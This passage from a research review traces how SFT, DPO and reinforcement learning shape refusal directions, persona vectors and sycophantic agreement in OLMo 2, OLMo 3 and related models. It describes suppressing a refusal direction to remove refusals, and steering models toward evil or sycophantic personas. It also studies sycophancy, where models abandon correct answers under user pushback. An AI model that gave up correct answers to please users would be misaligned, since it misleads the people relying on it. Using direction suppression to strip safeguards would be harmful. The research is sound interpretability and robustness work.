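The cleanest comparison in the study is between DPO and SimPO. The two runs used the same preference pairs, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and differed in the loss, its constants and the maximum text length. DPO lowered probe accuracy by about four points on Llama and Qwen, while SimPO barely changed it. Sinha and colleagues explain the gap by grouping SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the model iteratively, but SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, as DPO does. The learning rate may also have been too low for SimPO to change these models much. Separating the two explanations would require tuning the runs until both changed the models' outputs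 by the same amount, then comparing the activations.

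## Refusal directions in OLMo 2

The best-studied behavioural direction in chat models is the one for refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed it as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and called it a refusal direction. Intervention tests support the name, because suppressing the direction makes many chat models stop refusing, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests.

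In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed this direction through five released checkpoints of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters (1B). The checkpoints were the base model, SFT, DPO, a reinforcement learning checkpoint called RLVR1, and the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed the refusal direction using 60 harmful requests, compared it with the final model's direction, and measured how much of the model's refusal depended on it.

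The base model rarely refuses, and its refusal direction has almost no effect on behaviour. From SFT onward, every checkpoint refuses nearly all of the 60 requests. The SFT model already has a working refusal direction, and the directions at the later checkpoints point almost the same way. However, suppressing the direction removes substantially more refusals in the DPO, RLVR1 and Instruct models than in the SFT model, so the later models depend on it more.

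Refusal therefore changed after SFT in a way that the behavioural test detects but cosine similarity largely misses. DPO may have weakened other signals that also trigger refusals in the SFT model, or it may have made later layers respond more strongly to the same direction. The five checkpoints don't settle which of these happened.

The result for the base model is also limited because, as Labunets points out, the model may contain some other refusal mechanism that a difference in means can't find.

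### What the stage comparison leaves open

As Labunets cautions, a comparison between stages like this one does not isolate the effect of any single stage. Part of the cause may lie before SFT.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, showed this with an experiment on the same 1B architecture. They made six copies of a checkpoint from early in pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material (harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). All six then went through identical SFT and DPO.

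After SFT, the web copy and the safety copy refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy, averaged over three test sets. A gap also appeared when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a mathematics task in place of DPO. They measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether the two copies had different refusal directions after SFT. Still, two models that behave alike at one stage can respond differently to the next because of their pretraining data. The effect on Ai2's released models may be small, since it fell to near zero when the extra text was a tiny fraction of the pretraining before it.

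The experiment also shows that we can infer little about a training stage's effect from its name. Lu and colleagues' DPO, which used the general preference dataset UltraFeedback, reduced refusal, while Ai2's DPO checkpoint still refuses nearly everything in Labunets's test. The test prompts and preference data both differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but DPO clearly doesn't always reduce refusal.

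The training method can also change the refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B trained with SFT, with a variant called Ra-SFT, and with ORPO. In all three models, each method's refusal direction differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Among the three methods, SFT and ORPO gave the most similar directions, which makes sense because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss. In OLMo 2, by contrast, DPO and reinforcement learning started from a model that already had a refusal direction, and they largely kept it.

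### From a repeated opening to a shared direction

According to Labunets, refusals of very different requests depend on one direction because of the way refusals begin. Many answers in safety datasets open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", and the model starts either to refuse or to comply at the first token of its answer.

Let $h$ be the last layer's activation at the position that predicts the first token of the response. The model has an output vector $w_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of $w_k$ with $h$, then converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the training example opens with token $r$, the loss on that token is $-\log p_r$, and its gradient with respect to $h$ is

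$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r$$

A step against this gradient moves $h$ toward the output vector of the opening token and away from the average of the output vectors of the tokens the model currently expects. Suppose a hundred harmful requests, on topics from fraud to weapons, all have training answers that open with "I". The term $-w_r$ is then the same in all hundred gradients, so they point in roughly the same direction unless the other term cancels it.

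Training changes the weights, though, and affects the activations only through them. For a small step of size $\eta$ on one example, the activation at a given layer changes by approximately

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, J J^\top g$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of that activation with respect to the weights, and $g$ is now the gradient at the same layer. If both $g$ and $J$ are similar across harmful requests, the activations move in similar directions too. Over many such steps, harmful requests end up displaced from harmless ones along a shared direction, and subtracting the two averages recovers it.

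### Stable rank

To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$ and computes its stable rank:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$, ordered from largest to smallest, describe how much of the matrix lies along each of several perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are parallel, and 4 if they divide evenly among four perpendicular directions. Ordinary rank counts every direction that occurs, however faintly, whereas a faint direction hardly changes the stable rank.

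For the first tokens of refusals, the stable rank has a simple formula. Take a matrix $E$ with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token, and put a 1 in each row under the token that opens the refusal. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are just the counts of each token. With $N$ refusals, the counts sum to $N$. If the commonest token occurs $c_{\max}$ times, then

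$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is that token's share of all the openings. For 100 refusals, this gives:

| First tokens | Share of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 1 |
| 70 the same, 30 different | 70% | 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 |
| Four tokens, 25 times each | 25% | 4 |

The stable rank in the middle row is the same whether the other 30 refusals share one opening or have 30 different ones. A dataset can contain many rare variants and still have a stable rank near 1 if one opening dominates. OLMo 2's SFT data are public, so anyone can count the openings of its refusals and put the share of the most common one into this formula.

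The lemma, however, describes the training targets, which are far from the network's middle layers. Labunets proves that if a single invertible matrix maps the gradients at a late layer to those at an earlier one, their stable rank changes by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$ in either direction, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the matrix stretches space. This bound can be very loose. One linear map that Labunets fitted between layers had a $\kappa$ of about 15, which would allow the stable rank to grow or shrink more than 200-fold.

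The measured changes were much smaller. Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings and computed the gradients without training the model. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings, and in every setting it roughly doubled between the last layer and a middle one. The ratio between the stable rank of the targets and that of the middle-layer gradients varied more, from about 0.5 to 1.9. The lemma therefore predicts the direction of change in the middle layers better than its size.

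Labunets also tested whether the proposed training steps move activations along the refusal direction. For each example, Labunets took one tiny training step, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights. Steps toward refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps toward compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. In a middle layer, the main axis of these movements had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This is far above chance, but a cosine of 0.56 means that only about 31% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

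This test's main weakness is that it uses the finished Instruct model, which already refuses. The model's existing refusal mechanism may shape how its activations respond to a new training step, so the match could result from that mechanism rather than show how it arose. Taking the same steps from the base model, or from checkpoints within SFT, would test the origin more directly. Labunets also measured the stable rank of harmful prompts' activations relative to the average harmless activation, and found values of about 1 to 3, which means the activations are concentrated in a few directions. Some of that concentration would appear with any two well-separated groups of prompts, because the difference between their averages gives the activations a shared direction.

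### Varied openings

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction, varied openings should spread it across several. Labunets first tested this in the unchanged Instruct model by comparing sets of prompts whose refusals had more or less varied openings. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and their refusals depended slightly less on a single direction. This is only a correlation, because requests that get different openings may also differ in topic.

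Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals to teach the model to decline a topic it had previously answered. In the five versions of the dataset, the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, spread as evenly as possible. By the lemma, the targets had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13.3. Labunets fine-tuned the Instruct model separately on each version and compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions.

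In models trained on refusals with more varied openings, refusal was spread over more directions and depended less on any single one. In a separate comparison over the course of training, suppressing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by at most 37.5 points with 16. This suggests that developers could make refusal more robust just by varying the first few words of the refusals in the training data.

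The experiment is small, though. It covers one 1B model, 40 English questions and a harmless topic, and it starts from a model that had already learned to refuse other things. Labunets computed and tested each direction on the same prompts, and suppressed only one direction at a time. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence by themselves.

The theory also doesn't explain the pattern in the released checkpoints. It covers SFT on refusals, not DPO or reinforcement learning, but refusal in OLMo 2 became more dependent on the direction after SFT. In the fine-tuning runs, this dependence peaked around when the model first reached its highest refusal rate, then declined with further training. Something in the later stages of Ai2's recipe must have increased the dependence, and the contrast between chosen and rejected responses in DPO is an obvious candidate.

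### Truthfulness directions transfer better than refusal directions

If SFT builds the refusal direction, a direction computed from the base model shouldn't work well in models trained from it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this transfer test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and compared refusal with truthfulness. Their main example used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's base model, Ai2's Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model.

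For truthfulness, they took the difference in mean activations between true and false simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". This direction barely changed in post-training. On six test sets, a probe built from the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with an accuracy within 3.8 percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe, and was sometimes more accurate. For the SFT model, the gap was at most 2.2 points. The base direction also worked about as well as each model's own for flipping its answers between "true" and "false".

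Refusal directions gave a different result. The base model's direction had a very low cosine with those of the SFT and Instruct models. Du and colleagues then added directions to models answering harmless requests and counted the refusals:

| Model | No direction added | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT (8B) | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
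| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Transfer is poor in both the Llama and Gemma Instruct models, but Tülu 3 is a clear exception. The base direction made its SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but suppressing that direction did not affect the model's refusals of harmful ones. Qwen is a partial exception of the opposite kind, because suppressing the base direction removed nearly as many refusals as suppressing the chat model's own. Refusal directions therefore have "limited forward transferability" on average, but not in every model.

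Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have made the Instruct model less inclined to refuse than the SFT model. Comparing these two models can't test that idea, because Meta's Instruct model doesn't descend from Ai2's SFT checkpoint. The Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint does, and it is public. With its own refusal direction suppressed, the Tülu 3 SFT model still refused 79% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for Meta's Instruct model. This fits the pattern in OLMo 2, where the refusals of Ai2's SFT model also depend less on the direction than those of more fully trained models.

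The contrast between truthfulness and refusal isn't entirely fair either. The truthfulness test used activations from the same place in all three Llama models, but the refusal directions came from different token positions, and the base model had a different chat format. Some of the difference between the refusal directions may therefore come from the set-up. Gemma is better evidence for poor transfer, because its base and Instruct directions came from the same position.

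### Recognizing harm and refusing

The base model's direction may also fail because the standard method finds it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. In a chat model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, the difference reflects both what the request is about and whether the model will refuse. In a base model that rarely refuses, the difference mostly reflects what the request is about, so the direction may represent harmfulness rather than refusal.

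In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying models' mistakes. Chat models sometimes answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. They compared the activations at two token positions for these mistakes with those for correctly handled requests in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

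Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by harmfulness, so those for a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled those for other harmful requests. Activations at the last token of the chat template, just before the response, grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so those for the same request resembled those for harmless requests that the model answers. In Llama 2, the directions computed at these two positions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

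Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction thus changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction seems to act closer to the wording of the response. This fits Labunets's account, in which the refusal direction comes largely from the first words of refusals.

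A model's internal assessment that a request is harmful can also persist after the model stops refusing it. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful requests, the models' internal harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. Refusal scores from the later position also changed little, which is harder to explain. If the refusal signal remains after the model stops refusing, something after that position must have changed how the model uses the signal. A cosine between checkpoints could fail to show such a change at all, much as it fails to show the growing dependence on the direction in OLMo 2.

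Measuring both directions at each stage of OLMo 2 would show whether SFT changed the recognition of harm, the refusal signal or both. Labunets's direction comes from the position just before the response, so it is probably closer to Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction.

### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

An exploratory study posted on a web forum offers some evidence on recognition. The study tracked directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, fraud and privacy violations, through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model.

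The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at the first checkpoint, when the weights were still random, probably because the two sets of prompts used different words. When the team rewrote the test prompts with new vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. It came close to chance (0.5) only when the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones. A high probe score on a base model is therefore poor evidence that the model represents harm.

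Steering was more informative. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the Instruct model incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from later in pretraining modestly shifted its refusal rate in the expected way, and those from any post-training checkpoint did so much more strongly. A harm-related direction that the finished model can use therefore seems to exist before SFT. Steering toward harmfulness could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but steering away from it lowered the rate only a little, as one would expect if perceived harm is only one of several triggers for refusal.

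The harmfulness directions changed most between the base model and SFT, then stayed close to their new orientation through DPO and the final model, as the refusal direction does in OLMo 2. But Instruct SFT starts from Think SFT, so finding out how much of the shift came from training on reasoning traces would require computing the same directions at the Think SFT checkpoint.

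## Persona vectors in OLMo 3

Besides refusing some requests, a typical assistant is polite, fairly serious and eager to help. Post-training might build these traits from scratch or select them from what the model learned in pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues for selection. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a model needs some idea of who is speaking, so it learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas. In this account, post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and people who use a chat model are mostly talking to that character.

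The formal version of the persona selection model says that pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about which persona the Assistant is. If an example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, the probability of a persona $z$ changes as in Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

Suppose a polite and a rude Assistant start out equally likely, and the polite one is three times as likely to give a courteous response. One courteous example raises the probability of the polite Assistant from 50% to 75%, and three raise it to about 96%. A persona that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples follow. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, so the equation is best read as an analogy.

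If the theory is right, a base model should already represent traits such as rudeness, and the same representations should control those traits in the finished assistant. Both predictions could hold even if the theory were wrong, because any good model of English has to represent rudeness somehow. A failed prediction would therefore be stronger evidence against the theory than a successful one would be for it.

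Marks and colleagues accept that post-training also teaches new abilities, such as a developer's syntax for calling tools, and they leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They add that representations that post-training reuses may be easier to interpret than those it creates. If so, interpretability research would make selection look more common than it is.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

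Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, using chat models. They wrote system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) telling a model to show a trait or avoid it. A judge model scored the responses, and the persona vector was the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of responses. Adding the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination to a model's activations brought out those traits. Training data that changed a model's character also moved its activations along the same vectors, which Marks and colleagues take as a sign that prompting and training select personas in a similar way.

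Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona in models' activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its in-character responses for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to professional ones, and the model's default persona lay close to the professional end.

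The Assistant Axis is the mean activation in the model's default voice minus the mean activation across the roles. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, when told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. They gave the base version of Gemma role-play responses the chat version had written, and found nearly the same principal components as in the chat version. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model only had to represent the text it was given, and a ghost's monologue reads very differently from a consultant's advice.

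A steering test is more convincing. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the base models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual calling. The researchers conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters and gains other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

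*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emotions. Probes detected emotional content equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, although alignment training had rearranged the geometry. Neither study shows when these representations form in pretraining or what each post-training stage does to them.

### Four traits across pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studies both questions in OLMo 3 7B. It uses 17 checkpoints of the base model, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the Instruct branch. The four traits are evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

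Because base models don't reliably follow system prompts, the team instead wrote pairs of descriptions of a man named Alex. In one pair, he wants to cause harm in the first description and has a strong ethical compass in the second. The team followed each description with the start of a sentence, for example about Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and had the model continue it. They used five pairs of descriptions and 20 such situations for each trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 on coherence and on whether it expressed the intended character, and the team discarded any that scored below 50 on either.

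The team computed the persona vector at layer 16 or 20 from the remaining continuations. It then steered the model by adding the vector, scaled to that model's activations, while the model continued 20 neutral situations. The steering effect is the resulting rise in the judge's trait score.

After 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work. By 12.6 billion tokens, which the paper gives as the first 0.22% of pretraining, the team could extract vectors for the evil, sycophantic and impolite traits, with steering effects of 9.7, 12.1 and 16.9 points respectively. At 21 billion tokens, the model was given the start of a sentence about Alex's business competitors. Without steering, it continued the sentence by having Alex make things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors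 was to kill them.

Humour appeared later and remained weak, with an effect of 5.3 points in the final base model. Any of the four directions may have existed before these dates, because the method needs coherent text that shows the character.

Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels had almost no effect. The real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large, so they depend on the trait and not just on disturbing the model. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge gave nearly the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time, but only on pairs where it had scored one response below 20 and the other above 70, so this result doesn't show how well it judges small differences.

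The effects also vary a lot between checkpoints. The sycophancy effect was 7.2 points at 210 billion tokens, 42.5 at 415 billion and 22.1 at 1.25 trillion. With only 20 test situations, a difference of ten points between two checkpoints could easily be noise.

The vectors changed direction throughout pretraining, most of all near the start. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final base model's vector for the same trait. The content of the continuations also changed. The team sorted the evil continuations by motive and found that harm done for pleasure became more common early in training.

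The team also extracted evil vectors from dialogues and short stories. Their cosine similarities with each other and with the vector from the descriptions were below 0.5, yet steering with nearly every vector worked in every test format. Different directions can make a model sound evil, so successful steering at two checkpoints doesn't show that both use the same direction.

### Early vectors in the finished model

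Moskvoretskii and colleagues next added vectors from the base checkpoints to the post-trained models and concluded that persona directions from early in pretraining "remain effective after post-training". The values in their appendix support this much better for some traits than for others. These are the steering effects in the final Instruct model, with an asterisk where the effect was not statistically significant:

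| Where the vector came from | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8* | No vector |
| 415 billion tokens | +2.1 | +7.2 | +1.2* | +0.2* |
| 3.0 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Final base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| Instruct model itself | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

The earliest evil vector has a statistically significant effect (p < 0.001), but the effect is only a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. Sycophancy provides the strongest evidence that vectors from early checkpoints transfer to the final model. Impoliteness and humour vectors have little or no effect on the final model when they come from checkpoints before about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

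The SFT model was easier to steer toward evil than the final model. A vector extracted 29 billion tokens into training raised the SFT model's evil score by 11.9 points but the final model's by only 1.4. Some early directions therefore still work after SFT, but they may be too weak to be much use in the final model.

### What changes at SFT and DPO

The team also extracted a new vector from each post-trained checkpoint and used it to steer that same checkpoint:

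| Trait | Final base | SFT | DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +16.5 | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +16.2 | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | +38.1 | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +5.3 | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |

SFT lowered only the impolite effect, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to the polite tone of the SFT examples. They conclude that most of the suppression of personas happened at DPO, because the evil and sycophantic effects fell there and reinforcement learning changed little afterward.

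However, DPO only brought the evil effect back to roughly its base-model level, while the sycophantic effect stayed above its base level and the impolite effect rose. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that the effects increased at SFT because vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. The test format also changed, since the base model continued sentences about Alex while the post-trained models answered in their chat format.

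Using one fixed vector for all three post-trained models removes the extraction problem. The appendix has the numbers for the final base model's vectors:

| Trait | SFT | DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

The SFT model's own impoliteness vector had almost no effect on it, but the base model's vector raised its impoliteness by 20 points, so SFT didn't remove the model's capacity for rudeness. The SFT model may have stayed too polite to yield a good vector, even when the prompt asked for rudeness. The team also applied the base vector at a later layer and more strongly, which may explain part of the difference.

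The case for DPO is stronger in this comparison, because every effect falls. But the paper's explanation, that DPO introduced preference signals against harmful content, doesn't account for humour. Humour is harmless, yet its effect fell by half, as did those of evil and impoliteness. DPO may have made the model keep to its default tone in general. Rerunning DPO from the SFT checkpoint without the safety-related pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

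A smaller steering effect also doesn't mean that the model shows less of the trait by default, because the effect is the steered score minus the unsteered score. If steering raises a model's sycophancy score from 10 to 50, the effect is 40 points. If DPO raises the unsteered score to 25 and steering still raises it to 50, the effect drops to 25 points even though the model has become more sycophantic. This could have happened, since sycophantic agreement rises at DPO in the next section's experiments.

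The SFT column also includes the effect of Think SFT, which comes before Instruct SFT in this lineage and whose checkpoint the study did not test.

### Replication on Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 pretraining checkpoints of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. The earliest available checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm how early the vectors form in OLMo 3. The evil and impolite vectors already worked by that point, but the sycophantic vector was less reliable early on.

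Vectors from the Apertus base model also steer its Instruct version, but the traits rank differently. In OLMo 3, evil had the largest effect of the four. In Apertus, the final base vectors raised evil by only 4.5 points, compared with 29.8 for sycophancy and 28.7 for impoliteness. Evil vectors from earlier in Apertus's pretraining never added more than about 9 points, although the team applied the earliest ones at twice the strength of the latest. As in OLMo 3, the impoliteness vectors became reliable only at about 3 trillion tokens.

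How well a trait carries over therefore seems to depend on both the trait and the post-training recipe. The team tested only the final Instruct version of Apertus, so the finding that suppression happens mostly at DPO still comes from a single lineage.

### Volume and direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues sum up their results by saying that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". If that were strictly true, a vector from the base model should steer a post-trained model about as well as the model's own vector does. For three of the traits, the team used the same layer and strength for both, so we can compare them directly. The base vector's effect, as a share of the effect of the model's own vector, was:

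| Trait | SFT | DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 74% | 73% | 58% |
| Sycophantic | 24% | 30% | 35% |
| Humorous | 28% | 29% | 13% |

The claim is roughly right for evil, but for sycophancy and humour the base vector has only a fraction of the effect. Part of the shortfall may come from how the vectors were extracted, because instruction-tuned models produce clearer examples of a trait. The rest of the shortfall would mean that post-training rotated the directions or created new ones. The paper tracks cosine similarities only across pretraining. Computing them between the base, SFT and DPO vectors, with the same prompts at each checkpoint, would show how much the directions rotated.

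Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested a behavioural version of the same idea. They told models to answer as particular kinds of people, changed one attribute at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how far this shifted the log odds between two possible answers. Let $x$ be the shift at an earlier checkpoint and $y$ the shift for the same question at a later one. If training changed only the volume, then

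$$y = g\,x$$

with a single multiplier $g$ for all 57 attributes. Zhou and colleagues fitted the best $g$ for each stage and compared its error with the error from assuming that nothing had changed. This is how much of that error remained:

| Model | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |
| OLMo 2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo 3 | 97% | 27% |

In OLMo 3, scaling all persona effects by a single factor explains most of the change from DPO but almost none of the change from SFT. The two stages changed the effects by similar amounts, so DPO's better fit isn't just due to a smaller change. SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

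The study tested roles that the prompt assigned, not the assistant's own character, and it didn't examine activations. Its result still fits the steering data, where DPO roughly halved the effects of three of the base model's four vectors. "Volume" therefore seems to describe DPO's effect in OLMo 3 fairly well, but not SFT's.

The steering experiments also don't show whether the finished assistant uses any of these directions without steering. The unsteered base model scored about 1.5 out of 100 for evil, so steering with the evil vector mainly shows what the model can be made to write. To connect a direction to the Assistant's ordinary character, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model's normal responses change, as Labunets did for refusal. Sycophancy is the natural trait to start with, because assistants often show it without steering.

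## Sycophantic agreement and the choice of teacher models

Assistants also show sycophancy without any steering, such as when they give up a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced this behavior in OLMo 3 7B first to a training stage, then to one part of that stage's data, and finally to the two models that wrote the responses. They could go beyond comparing training stages because they retrained the model dozens of times, changing parts of the training recipe.

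The test for sycophantic agreement is a two-turn conversation. The model answers a four-option question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the user then objects without naming another answer, for example by asking whether the model is sure or by claiming that a textbook disagrees. The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones, averaged over 11 objections and 1,000 questions. All 49 models in the study answer these questions correctly at first, so differences in knowledge don't affect the comparison. This condition restricts the test to easy questions, since only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 questions met it.

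On the Instruct branch, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in the final model. It rose during DPO, the same stage at which the steering effect of the sycophantic persona vector fell. These rates are averages, and individual objections differed widely. One never changed an answer in either the SFT or the DPO model, while another changed 65.4% of answers after SFT and 92.1% after DPO.

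### Delta learning and the preference data

The DPO data for OLMo 3 7B Instruct contain about 260,000 pairs from three sources. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected responses from those of 23 open models. Each of the last 10,000 pairs consists of two multi-turn conversations that differ only in the final turn. Ettinger and colleagues generated those final turns with either the same two Qwen models or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

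The Qwen pairs use delta learning, as the Think branch's preference data do. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. In their clearest demonstration, they counted the bold section headings written by Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which initially averaged 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged from 5.9.

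Geng and colleagues also found that a model trained with DPO to prefer a 3B model's responses to a 1.5B model's matched the official Tülu 3 8B model on 11 benchmarks, without the GPT-4o labelling that cost roughly $10,000 in the original recipe. But in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on pairs of responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B changed several models' average benchmark scores by less than a percentage point.

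The headings experiment suggests how sycophancy could become excessive. DPO has no target level for a trait that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so the student can show more of that trait than either teacher.

### Retraining on parts of the data

Blank and colleagues started new DPO runs from the released SFT checkpoint, using Ai2's settings and different data:

| DPO data | Sycophantic agreement rate |
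|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| Full mix (official DPO checkpoint) | 31.6% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| Delta-learning pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The GPT-judged pairs alone produced 45% of the official rise, while the delta-learning pairs alone produced more than the full rise. The two subsets are the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the delta-learning run, but its appendix gives 38.1%.) On this test, Qwen3-32B changes only 13.6% of its answers and Qwen3-0.6B changes 0.6%. The student therefore became almost three times as sycophantic as its more sycophantic teacher, the same kind of overshoot as with the headings.

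The reversed run used the same prompts and texts, so the effect depends on which model wrote the chosen responses. But reversing the labels also damaged the model. Its accuracy on all of MMLU was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original order, and about a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice. Some of the drop in sycophancy may be a side effect of learning to write like a 0.6B model.

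### Why the ratio between teachers should matter

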